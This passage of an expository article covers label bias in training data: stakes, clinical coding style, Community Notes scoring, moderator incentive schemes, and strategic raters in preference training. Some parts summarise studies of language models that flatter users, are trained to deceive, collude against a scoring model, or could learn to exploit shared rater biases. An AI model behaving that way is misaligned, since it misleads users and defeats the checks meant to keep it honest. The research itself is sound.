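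The second test used crowd workers' hate-speech labels for posts about young adults or seniors, and checked them against a more careful measure covering eight dimensions of hate speech. The separate models again caught more of the errors than the ordinary method did, and about the same share of their deletions was justified.

Both tests grouped the people the data describe. Training a separate model for each group of authors instead could hide errors that come from a stake. In the invented population, errors fell at random within each group and true state, so they stood out. Errors that come from a stake may instead cluster among borderline cases, and a model trained only on those authors' labels would learn the pattern, so nothing would look suspicious. It would make more sense to train a model on labels from authors without a stake, apply it to the other group's records, and send the disagreements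 to a checker.

### Two explanations that fit the same labels

Suppose authors report a condition in 30% of 5,000 records, and everybody accepts that their sensitivity is 90%. At least two explanations fit exactly:

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 30%

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 30%

There could be 1,000 ill people and 600 false positives, or 1,250 ill people and 375 false positives. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, any true illness rate from zero to 33% is possible, depending on the false positive rate. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Each explanation predicts the same labels, so collecting more of them can't show which is right. The argument over Medicare coding is an example, because sicker members and fuller recording both raise a plan's risk scores. In their 2022 paper on collecting more data, Li and colleagues make the general point that the data alone can't show whether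 label bias is present, because that depends on what the developer wanted the label to measure.

Adding details about the patients helps only if we make a further assumption, such as that the false positive rate is the same for everyone. It then couldn't exceed the lowest reported rate in any group of patients, so a reported rate of 10% among young adults would rule out the first explanation. But authors probably make fewer false positives among people who are obviously healthy, and if so, we can learn little about borderline cases from a low rate in that group.

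Outside information can decide, because the two explanations differ in what they predict for it.

| | True rate 20%, false positive rate 15% | True rate 25%, false positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 30% | 30% |
| Positive labels that a checker would confirm | 60% | 75% |
| Reported rate if the false positive rate were 5% | 22% | 26% |

If the developer checks 100 randomly chosen positive labels, the share confirmed will have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 60% from 75% fairly reliably. The 90% sensitivity is usually in doubt, and when it is, the developer would have to check negative labels too.

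The last row applies to authors without the stake who see comparable cases, or to the same authors after a rule change removes the stake. Unlike the checked sample, both comparisons require the assumption that somebody knows where the false positive rate ends up. A fall from 30% to 26% could mean that the second explanation is right, or that the first is right and old habits kept the false positive rate at 10%.

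### How more labels can make things worse

Extra labels from the same authors make an estimate more precise but not more accurate. Suppose the true rate is 20%, but authors with a stake report 30%. Checking 100 random cases would give the developer an estimate of about 20%, with a standard error of 4 points, while using 100,000 of the authors' labels would give about 30%, with a standard error of 0.14 points.

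Pooling records from authors with and without a stake can make the estimate worse. The 5,000 records from authors without a stake give a rate of 22%. Adding the 5,000 from authors with a stake raises the estimate to 26%, and adding 45,000 such records instead would raise it to 29.2%.

Li and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on US census records in which a similar problem distorted the data collection itself. The recorded label was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which was true of about a third of the men and a tenth of the women. The researchers then created hypothetical true labels, on the assumption that income understated what women deserved, by changing randomly chosen women's labels from negative to positive until the two rates matched. A program started with ten labelled people and chose up to 200 more to label, using criteria meant to both improve the model and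 narrow the gap between men and women.

The model seemed more accurate for women when scored against the recorded labels, and the gap narrowed somewhat as labels came in. It was less accurate for women when scored against the invented true state, and that gap grew. A program that spends its budget on whichever group has the lower accuracy on the recorded labels would therefore have collected more labels for men. The invented true state is an extreme assumption, so the result is not an estimate of bias in incomes. It does show that a developer can't use distorted labels to decide where better labels are needed.

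### Coding style

Another way to model authors is to describe their habits. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) does this for the people who turn clinical notes into billing codes. Two teams had independently coded 110 outpatient notes, and the codes that both teams chose made up 73% of the codes that either chose. Two clinical coders then audited every diagnosis code and judged 89.8% of one team's codes and 86.4% of the other's to be defensible. Removing the indefensible codes raised agreement only to 77%.

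Most of the disagreement was between codes that an auditor would accept. On one note, the teams had no code in common. They coded the same main complaint at different levels of detail, and one team added an administrative code while the other added one for the patient's quadriplegia. The auditor accepted all four codes. A developer who had only one team's codes would have counted four errors in the other's, two missing codes and two wrong ones.

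Shing and colleagues call the systematic part of such differences "style" and model the probability of a code given both the note and the style. Their profile has ten parts, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Six concern diagnoses:

- how many of the patient's problems to code
- how far to infer a diagnosis from drugs and test results
- how many administrative codes to add
- how specific to be
- whether a condition has to be under active treatment
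- how many accompanying illnesses to include

The other four concern procedures: how much evidence a procedure needs, whether to choose the lowest or the highest defensible level for a visit, how freely to add modifiers, and how many diagnoses to link to each procedure. A language model read 150 coded notes from each data set and scored the coders' style. The researchers averaged the scores, turned them into written instructions, and put those before each new note, without retraining the coding model.

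They measured success by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the model finds most of the codes the coders assigned and adds few others.

| Diagnosis codes from | No style | Matched style | Every part at 1 | Every part at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 14.4 |
| Public outpatient notes, first team | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
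| Public outpatient notes, second team | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| Inpatient discharge summaries | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 | 38.4 |

Matching the style raised the score by 15 to 26 points on outpatient notes, and the most expansive style lowered it by 14 to 21. On the hospitals' outpatient notes, setting every part to 1 achieved 22 of the 26 points, so most of that gain came from instructing the model to code less. A carefully written prompt with no style profile also produced part of the improvement. Averaged over all five data sets, matching the style added 14 points to the plain prompt but only 7 to the careful one.

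The profile also fails to explain the disagreement that motivated it. The two teams that coded the same notes have almost identical average profiles, differing mainly in how readily they inferred a diagnosis. Shing and colleagues accept that the profile's ten parts must not capture whatever makes the two teams differ.

On inpatient records, matching the style lowered the score by nearly 3 points. The researchers suspect the problem is their scale, which they developed on outpatient notes averaging 2.3 codes each. Inpatient stays averaged 14.5 codes, and their profile was already near the top of the scale on several parts, which left little room to describe differences. The coders had also worked from the full hospital record, while the model had only the discharge summary, and a description of style could not supply the missing facts. For procedure codes, matching the style raised the score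 by 5 points on one outpatient data set and lowered it by nearly 2 on the other.

Even where matching a team's style works, it predicts what that team would write, so a higher score is not evidence that the team is right. The auditors compared codes with notes, not with patients. Shing and colleagues don't try to explain where styles come from, and they warn that some preferences, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor called only probable, come close to breaking the rules. A stake could be one source of style. For example, choosing the highest defensible level for a visit is a style that also brings in more money. A developer could look for this effect by estimating the same coders' style profile before and after a change in payment.

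### Choosing an author at prediction time

A model that takes the author as an input needs a value for it when it meets a new case that nobody has labelled. The choice matters most for patients who are probably healthy. With the error rates from the invented data set, the possible settings give:

| Author setting | Patient with a true chance of 5% | Patient with a true chance of 40% |
|---|---|---|
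| Authors who earn more for a positive | 19% | 45% |
| Authors who earn the same either way | 9% | 39% |
| Average of the two | 14% | 42% |
| None: true state, calculated from the error rates | 5% | 40% |

An insurer forecasting next year's claims should use the first setting, because it wants to know what those authors will write. For diagnosis, the last row is the right target, but it requires error rates from a checked sample. Without those rates, it is often reasonable to choose the authors who have no stake, though this keeps their own mistakes, including the omission of any illness they had no reason to record. There is little reason to average, because the result depends on how many records each group contributed.

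Changing the setting may not remove the whole effect, because the model can also infer the author from the wording of the notes. A developer can test for this by running the invented records through both settings. The average prediction should move by 8 points, and a move of only 3 would suggest that the model has stored most of the author's effect elsewhere. The setting also doesn't help with a kind of patient whom only one group saw.

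Whoever chooses the setting may also have a stake. A hospital that buys coding software with an adjustable style could ask for the most expansive one auditors accept. The provenance record for each label the software writes should therefore include the setting.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, is the best-known system that models its raters. Contributors write short notes adding context to posts that may be misleading, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. Many raters have a stake in influence, since a note can embarrass a politician they like or dislike. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the model behind it, using the programme's earlier name. It predicts each rating, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not, as

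predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is a general level, i(rater) is the rater's leniency, and the two f terms are positions on a scale of viewpoints. A high rating is more likely when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero. The program estimates all these values, including the viewpoints, from the ratings alone by finding the best fit, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on μ and the i terms than on viewpoints, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible. The note's score, i(note), captures what is left over. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its score reached 0.40 and classed it as unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

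Suppose eight raters have a viewpoint of +1 and two have −1, all are equally lenient, and μ is 0.4. If we leave out the penalties, two notes with the same share of helpful ratings get very different scores.

| | Helpful ratings from the eight | Helpful ratings from the two | Overall | f(note) | Score, i(note) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 | 0 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Note B | 6 | 2 | 80% | −0.125 | 0.475 |

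For note A, the two sides' ratings give the equations 0.4 + i + f = 1 and 0.4 + i − f = 0, so i = 0.10. Only note B appears on X. This model gives the two dissenters as much weight as the other eight raters combined, whereas a median of raters' preferences limits how far an extreme rater can move the result.

In effect, the score describes how a rater with a viewpoint of zero, the middle of the raters' range, would judge the note. Using zero is another choice of author setting. If one side is right about a factual question and the other is wrong, there is no particular reason to expect a rater in the middle to be correct.

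The model removes the effect of viewpoint only where raters disagree. If all ten rate a note helpful because they share a misconception, f(note) is zero and the score is 0.6, the highest possible here. The same would happen with doctors who disagree about politics but all earn more for a diagnosis. The model could separate a payment effect from the patient's condition only if authors with different payment rules labelled the same patients.

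Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users who weren't contributors. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a large majority of votes. They used that survey to pick the algorithm, so the 41% may overstate the effect. In a second survey, in April 2022, the figure was 26%. A persuasive but false note would also reduce agreement, so these figures are better evidence that the notes influence readers than that they are accurate. X's team cites a study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate.

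After the model adjusts for raters' viewpoint and leniency, it counts every rating equally. Goyal and colleagues proposed giving more weight to raters whose ratings follow the estimated quality of notes more closely. Under this weighting, raters who share an error would still support one another. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings on busy notes to match the old model's accuracy. But they had no ground truth for note quality, so on real data they could judge the method only by its consistency and its resistance to simulated attacks.

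X has let AI programs write Community Notes since September 2025, though human raters still decide which notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that one program, built by X's own team, wrote 52% of the notes shown in June. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, attributes 55% of the notes shown in September to six accounts that X operates.

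Miller and colleagues trained a version of the company's language model, Grok, on Community Notes data, so the raters' judgements have become training labels for the note writer. Other parts of the program filter out or delete notes that seem unlikely to win approval. If raters on both sides share a bias, such as a preference for confident wording, the program could learn to exploit it, and the viewpoint term wouldn't correct for that.

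The programme's output is also risky to use as a label for other models. About 88% of all notes are stuck at "needs more ratings", according to DiResta. A note needs roughly ten ratings to be shown, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the undecided notes had fewer. Others fail because the subject is too partisan. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes posts claiming that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The governor, law enforcement officials and the Associated Press disputed the claims, and people and AI programs submitted notes correcting them, but none of the notes was shown. A developer who trains a misinformation detector on whether a post carries a note would be labelling those posts as accurate. It would be safer to treat a post without a note as unlabelled.

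## Moderators and paid raters, and rewards for accurate labels

An employer can try to pay for accuracy instead of correcting for a labeler's slant afterwards. The aim is for labelers to earn the most by giving the label they believe. In Gujarat, the researchers could use re-checks to judge accuracy. Employers have no such measurement for forum posts or chatbot answers, so they often score each label against another person's.

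### Speed targets, accuracy scores and policy

Gebrekidan (2026), in *Unveiling*, interviewed eleven people who worked on moderation for TikTok in London. Moderators' target was first 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour, or about 21 seconds each. They mostly watched at double speed. They had to keep an accuracy score above 90%, and a lower score meant lower pay. According to one moderator, scoring below 90% three times in a row could lead to dismissal. When people disagreed about a post, a quality analyst decided who was right.

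Bonuses put more of a moderator's pay at stake. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, which draws on a survey of 206 moderators and more than forty interviews, reports that productivity bonuses made up as much as half of some moderators' pay. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) puts the maximum at a quarter. Some moderators told UNI Global Union that after an error they had to rewatch the disturbing material until they gave the correct judgement, which is another reason to give the answer the reviewer expects.

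Unions published or supported two of these three accounts, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. None of the three measured how often the pressure changed a label.

The reviewer's answer depends on the employer's policy, which can change suddenly. After Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025, removals fell by as much as 50% and mistaken removals halved, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If removals and mistaken removals both halve, the share of removals that are mistaken stays the same. Changes in the law can have even larger effects. Meta restricted 148 million items under local laws in the first half of 2024 and 84.6 million in the second half, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The number fell to 35 million in the first half of 2025, mainly because of fewer automated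 blocks in Indonesia (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025)). A developer who trains on "removed" or "restricted" labels therefore needs to know which policy applied on the day each label was made.

Appeals are a partial check on moderators' labels. But people mostly appeal when a platform takes down their own post, so successful appeals reveal many more wrongful removals than wrongful approvals. The person who decides the appeal also works under the employer's policy.

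Raters who do small tasks online have less to lose from a bad label if they get paid anyway. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowdworkers to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several. They had to discard the work of 23, partly because of inattention, and this raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Refusing to pay for bad work would give raters a reason to concentrate, but it would also encourage the guessing that Munir and colleagues describe.

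Volunteer moderators have no wages at stake, but they may care a great deal about the kind of community their decisions produce. They may remove a permissible post because they want its author to leave.

### How agreement scores reward guessing

An "accuracy" score based on a reviewer's decisions measures agreement with the reviewer. Suppose a moderator is 70% sure that a post breaks the rules, but knows that the reviewer allows 60% of posts like it. Answering "violation" will match the reviewer 40% of the time, and answering "allowed" will match 60% of the time. A moderator who needs a score above 90% can disagree with the reviewer, however sincerely, on fewer than 10% of posts. As moderators learn the reviewer's habits, their scores rise whether or not the reviewer is right. A data set that lists hundreds of moderators as the authors of its labels may then mostly contain the opinions of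 a few reviewers.

Moderators can contest a reviewer's decision, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) found that such disputes took time and attention and worsened the atmosphere. A moderator who has 21 seconds per video has little time to contest decisions.

Comparing moderators with each other instead of with a reviewer doesn't solve the problem. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can verify, and calls simple agreement schemes "disguised guessing games". If two people are rewarded for giving the same answer, one who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to write just "lynx", because the other probably won't know the species.

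The effect is strongest for rare events. Suppose one post in ten breaks the rules and each moderator judges correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A moderator will see a violation in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of posts. The chance that a colleague sees one in the same post is then

(0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²) / 0.26 = 38%

A moderator who sees a violation will match an honest colleague 38% of the time by reporting it and 62% of the time by denying it. Paying for agreement therefore rewards moderators for denying violations they saw, and a model trained on the resulting labels would miss many violations.

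### Hidden test items

An employer who knows the right answer for some items can mix them into the ordinary work without telling the raters which they are. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study this with a principal-agent model, which economists use to describe an employer who can't observe how hard an employee works. The employer announces a base wage, a bonus and a test. The rater then decides how hard to work, and gets the bonus if their answers to the hidden items suggest they worked hard enough.

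Suppose raters earn a bonus for getting at least 18 of 20 hidden items right. A careful rater who gets 95% of items right earns it 92% of the time. If the same rater flips a coin on a quarter of the items, they get about 84% right and earn the bonus only 35% of the time.

Liu and colleagues show that adding hidden items makes the test more precise but only slowly reduces the employer's loss compared with observing effort directly. With n hidden items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 items to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. If effort were fixed, the test's mistakes would fall exponentially with n. But a rater facing a more precise test can safely reduce effort to just above what it requires, and an employer who wants to prevent this has to raise the standard.

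The test items also need to look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 paid raters, Liu and colleagues compared ordinary-looking items that had a clear answer with items that contained an instruction, such as to pick the first option. The ordinary-looking items were better at identifying careless raters, since accuracy on the remaining work differed more between raters who passed and raters who failed. This doesn't show that the items made anyone more careful, because the raters who passed may have been more careful anyway.

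The researchers chose as clear items those on which a reward model was most confident. This method is convenient, but it tests attention more than honesty, because a rater with a stake could answer every clear item correctly and still decide all the doubtful ones in their own favour. If the reward model was trained on slanted labels, raters who share the slant will also find the test easier.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) suggests asking raters to label some items twice and checking whether they agree with themselves. This doesn't require known answers, but a rater with a consistent bias will give the same wrong answer both times.

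### Rewards without known answers

Three schemes try to reward honest labels when nobody knows any of the correct answers. Each compares a person's label with other people's labels, but none pays for agreement alone.

**Peer prediction** is the method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which appeared in a journal in 2005. It treats a label as a forecast of a colleague's label. In the example, someone who sees a violation should expect a colleague to report one with a probability of 38%, and someone who sees none should expect it with a probability of 22%. The moderator writes only the label. The payment system turns it into the matching forecast and pays according to a proper scoring rule, under which people maximise their expected pay by giving the forecast they believe. One such rule is

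score = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

where the outcome is 1 if the colleague reports a violation and 0 otherwise. A moderator who saw a violation expects 0.763 for reporting it and 0.735 for denying it, so honesty pays slightly better. To calculate the forecasts, however, the employer has to know how common violations are and how often moderators get them right.

**The Bayesian truth serum** removes that requirement. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. The answer earns

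log(share of people who gave it / share the group predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people expected, even if most people gave a different one. Seeing a violation makes you think that others will see one too, while the colleagues who saw none predict fewer, so you should expect "violation" to be surprisingly common. If a large group judges the same post, a moderator who sees a violation expects about +0.13 for reporting it and −0.31 for denying it.

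**The multi-task rule** comes from Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). It requires each person to label several posts, but nobody has to make predictions. In a simple form, the score for a label is 1 if it matches the colleague's label on the same post, minus 1 if it also matches the colleague's label on a *different* post. The subtraction removes the advantage of giving a common answer. For a moderator who saw a violation, the expected scores are

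report it: 38% − 26% = +0.12

deny it: 62% − 74% = −0.12

The table gives expected scores for the same example. The two middle columns are for a moderator who saw a violation and has honest colleagues. The last two are averages over all posts.

| Rule | Report the violation | Deny it | Everybody is honest | Everybody always answers "allowed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
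| Peer prediction | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Bayesian truth serum (payment for the answer) | 0.13 | −0.31 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Multi-task rule | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |

Under peer prediction, a moderator earns the most by answering honestly if their colleagues do too, but the group earns more if everybody answers "allowed" without looking at the posts. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) describes this problem with the original payments. The other two schemes pay nothing for that strategy. They still can't distinguish honest moderators from a group that swaps the two answers on every post, although a group has no obvious reason to do that.

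These scores assume that the moderator has no other reason to prefer an answer. If an outsider offers one dollar for each violation a moderator denies, the employer has to make honesty worth over a dollar more than the lie. Honesty raises the moderator's expected multi-task score by 0.25 in this case, so the employer has to pay slightly more than $4 per point. The opposite lie loses fewer points. A moderator who saw no violation expects +0.04 for honesty and −0.04 for inventing one, so if inventing one earns a dollar, the employer has to pay more than $11 per point. The employer therefore needs to know which lie the moderator would gain from before setting the reward.

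### Do people respond to these rewards?

Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using such schemes yet, mainly because few people understand how they work. In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested a very simple peer-prediction game and showed players what each combination of answers would pay. Over repeated rounds, players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while a group on flat pay answered more honestly. But the experiment favoured flat pay because telling the truth took no effort.

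In most tests of the truth serum, researchers have avoided the difficulty by telling participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the method. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it works fairly well. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and in some experiments paid them a little for every name they claimed to know. Telling people that honesty would pay more almost eliminated the exaggeration. But an employer could make the same promise without using any scoring rule. The promise may also be untrue, since honesty pays best only if others are honest too.

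One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments is better evidence for the serum itself. Its participants received no such promise and only saw their scores change as they went along, but they still claimed to recognise fewer invented names over time.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) fully explained to participants a related scheme, in which people bet on others' answers. Before answering a question, participants could do an extra unpaid task to get more information. Those who bet on their peers did the extra task more often than those on flat pay, but less often than those who bet on the true answer. So rewarding bets on peers can motivate people to look more carefully, though knowing that somebody will check the answer works better.

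These participants had small amounts at stake. A professional moderator may also care less about the average score than about staying above a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that the usual guarantees apply to people who value every additional point equally. Someone who will lose their job if they score below 90% may accept a lower average to reduce the chance of a bad month. The paper develops rules meant to make honesty the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) extends such a guarantee to rankings, a format employers also use for chatbot answers.

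### Raters who copy an AI

All these schemes reward information that two people share, whether or not it has anything to do with the truth. Suppose moderators stop reading posts and answer "violation" whenever a post contains a word from a certain list, as 26% of posts do. Two moderators' answers will then always match on the same post, and will match on 62% of pairs of different posts. Under the multi-task rule, they then earn an average of 0.38 per post, nearly six times what honest moderators earn.

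An AI model is a much more convenient shared cue than a word list. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on one summarising task used a language model. This is harder to detect when the answer is a single click, because there is no writing style to examine. In a set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, GPT-4's choices were more closely related to human raters' choices than two experts' choices were to each other. A rater who secretly copied GPT-4 would therefore have scored well on agreement.

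Zhang and colleagues propose that the employer also label the items with an AI model, and apply the multi-task rule only among items that received the same AI label. Two raters who copied that label give the same answer to every item in such a set, so they match on different items as often as on the same item, and their score is zero. Raters who use their own judgement can still agree for reasons that the AI label doesn't capture.

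To test this, the researchers replaced some human raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and others nearly always gave the most common answer. On the chatbot comparisons, a randomly chosen human scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% under the ordinary rule. On the toxicity labels, the figure rose only from 89% to 91%.

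The method works best if the employer uses the same model as the cheats, but in practice the employer has to guess which model that is. When the models differed, the method often failed to remove all of the agreement between copied labels and human labels. A rater who reads the item and then blends their own view with the AI's may also escape detection. GPT-4 is now an old model, and as AI labels get closer to careful human ones, the rule has less of a difference to reward.

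An employer can't generate a copy of a shared motive and remove it from the comparison in the same way, so these schemes are a poor defence against a stake that all the authors share.

### Using the rewards to train language models

Scoring rules are in one respect easier to use with language models than with people. A model doesn't need to understand the rule, because training changes the model in whatever direction raises its score.

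*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy resembles a moderator's habit of giving the reviewer's answer. For each true-or-false question, a user pressed the model towards one view, and the model produced a group of responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how the rest of the group would answer, and the serum's score was the reward. Training did not use the correct answers. After training, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

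A simpler scheme, which asks for no predictions but gives a larger reward for matching on a rarer answer, worked about as well. Two versions of the serum without this extra reward did not reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the extra reward causes the improvement, though they tested only four schemes on one data set. The reward also depends only on the model's own beliefs, so this training won't correct the model where it is confidently wrong.

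Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored each model's answer by how much it helped a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer:

score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a judge model with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly worked less well.

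Across areas of mathematics, average scores rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.80), but in general knowledge they fell as accuracy rose (−0.56). Collusion could also make deceptive answers score higher than honest ones. In groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, this happened once at least half of the group was deceptive. Results were better with a smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

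### When the stake is too large

Employers can make collusion harder by pairing moderators at random and keeping the pairs secret. That doesn't help if everyone works in the same office and has heard which answers pay.

A large outside stake makes accuracy rewards expensive even if nobody colludes. In the moderation example, deterring invented violations worth one dollar each requires paying $11.42 per point. Honest moderators earn an average of 0.065 points per post, so the reward costs about 74 cents per label. If a false positive is worth $300, as the diagnosis was in earlier examples, the reward costs about $222 per label at the same error rates. Individual scores can also be negative, so an employer who can't fine people has to add enough base pay to cover the losses.

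At those prices, paying for a checked sample makes more sense if the true state can be measured. Lehmann advises against such schemes wherever verification is possible, because a reward based on the truth doesn't depend on what other people report.

Neither solution helps much with volunteers. A volunteer who removes posts to drive a rival faction out of a forum has no wage to adjust, and often there is no true answer to check their decisions against. Most of these schemes assume that people care only about the reward. Lehmann notes that people who also care about the consequences of their answers require different methods.

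## Preference training with raters who want to influence the model

Someone who rates a chatbot's answers may care more about how the chatbot behaves afterwards than about the pay. How much such a rater can change that behaviour depends on how developers use the ratings to train the chatbot.

### From choices to behaviour

The reward model links its scores r to raters' choices through the formula given earlier, which researchers call Bradley–Terry:

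P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. If 80% of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If 73% choose B over C, B scores about 1 point higher than C, and the formula predicts that 92% would choose A over C, even if nobody compared them. The reward model also scores outputs that resemble the rated ones, so a slanted choice can affect outputs the rater never saw.

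Developers then train the chatbot itself, which researchers call the policy, to produce high-scoring outputs. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible policy follows

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

When β is small, this magnifies narrow majorities. Suppose β is 0.1 and answers A and B were equally likely before training. If 45 of 100 raters choose A, its score is 0.20 below B's, and the trained chatbot gives A 12% of the time. If ten raters switch from B to A, the chatbot gives A 88% of the time. A small organised group can therefore have a large effect where opinion is evenly divided.

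### Steering the model or protecting oneself

Some raters have a stake in the final model, such as someone who wants chatbots to speak well of a political party. This differs from having a stake in the event being described, as hospital staff do when they choose between two summaries of their own mistake. The staff may prefer the vaguer "the patient reacted badly to the medication" to "the patient received ten times the prescribed dose" without thinking about what a model will learn from their choice.

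In the hospital case, there is a true state that someone else can check in the pharmacy log, so a checked sample or separate error rates for each group of authors can work as they do for diagnoses. There is no such record of how a chatbot should talk about a political party, and the worry is that a rater will misstate a preference to get more than a fair share of influence.

A method that removes the reward for misstating preferences doesn't help with the hospital staff, because they are truthfully reporting which summary they prefer. The wording of the question matters more, because someone can check their choice against the log only if the developer asks which summary is more accurate, rather than which is better.

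### Why averages invite exaggeration

Suppose five raters each report how cautious a chatbot should be, and the developer uses the mean. The levels they actually want are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, so honest reports give a mean of 23/5 = 4.6. If the last rater reports 31 instead of 9, the mean becomes 45/5 = 9, the level that rater wanted.

The median, or middle value, stays at 4. The last rater can change it only by reporting a value below 4, which would move it further from the value they want. The other raters can't bring it closer to their own wishes by misreporting either, so none of them gains from it as long as each prefers a closer result.

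A limit on the scale also helps, though the median doesn't need one. If nobody can report more than 10, the last rater can raise the mean to at most 4.8.

The median fails once three of the five raters share a stake. If an employer pays the raters who wanted 4, 5 and 9 to report 9, the values are 2, 3, 9, 9 and 9, and the median is 9. If the employer pays only the raters who wanted 5 and 9, the median is still 4. One person with three accounts would have the same effect as three colluding raters.

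Chatbot raters choose between outputs and don't normally report numbers, but they can exaggerate all the same. A rater with a mild preference for cautious answers might choose them in 60 of 100 comparisons, which implies a score difference of 0.41. By choosing them every time, the rater appears to have a preference about eleven times as strong. (This adds one imaginary choice each way, since the estimate would otherwise be infinite.)

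### Pooled choices work like a Borda count

Developers often fit a single reward model to all raters' choices, without estimating what each rater wants. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine learning as collective decision-making, describes research showing that such training implicitly applies a voting rule, most notably the Borda count. Under this rule, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. If raters compare every pair of outputs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the outputs by total wins.

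The Borda count is easy to manipulate. For example, three raters might prefer answer A to B to C, while two prefer B to A to C. A wins if everyone ranks the answers honestly, but B wins if the two raters falsely rank A below C.

| Answer | Wins if everybody is honest | Wins if the two misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Now B has the highest score, although three of the five raters still choose A over B. The two raters didn't change any of their choices involving B, so a developer who looks for manipulation only in comparisons involving the winning answer would miss it.

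Deceptive ratings leave evidence if the dataset records who made each choice. A rater who often prefers an obviously bad answer to a good one is either careless or strategic. A careless rater should also make this mistake when the good answer favors their own side, so errors that mostly hurt the other side suggest that the rater is being strategic.

### What a strategyproof method costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analysed these incentives mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of k raters compares n pairs of outputs that the developer has fixed in advance. Each output has d features, and how much a rater likes it is a weighted sum of those features. Honest raters choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their true weights, while strategic raters choose as if they had different weights. Each rater wants a final policy they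 like as much as possible, and the developer wants the policy that raters like most on average. A method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a policy they like better by using false weights, whatever the other raters do.

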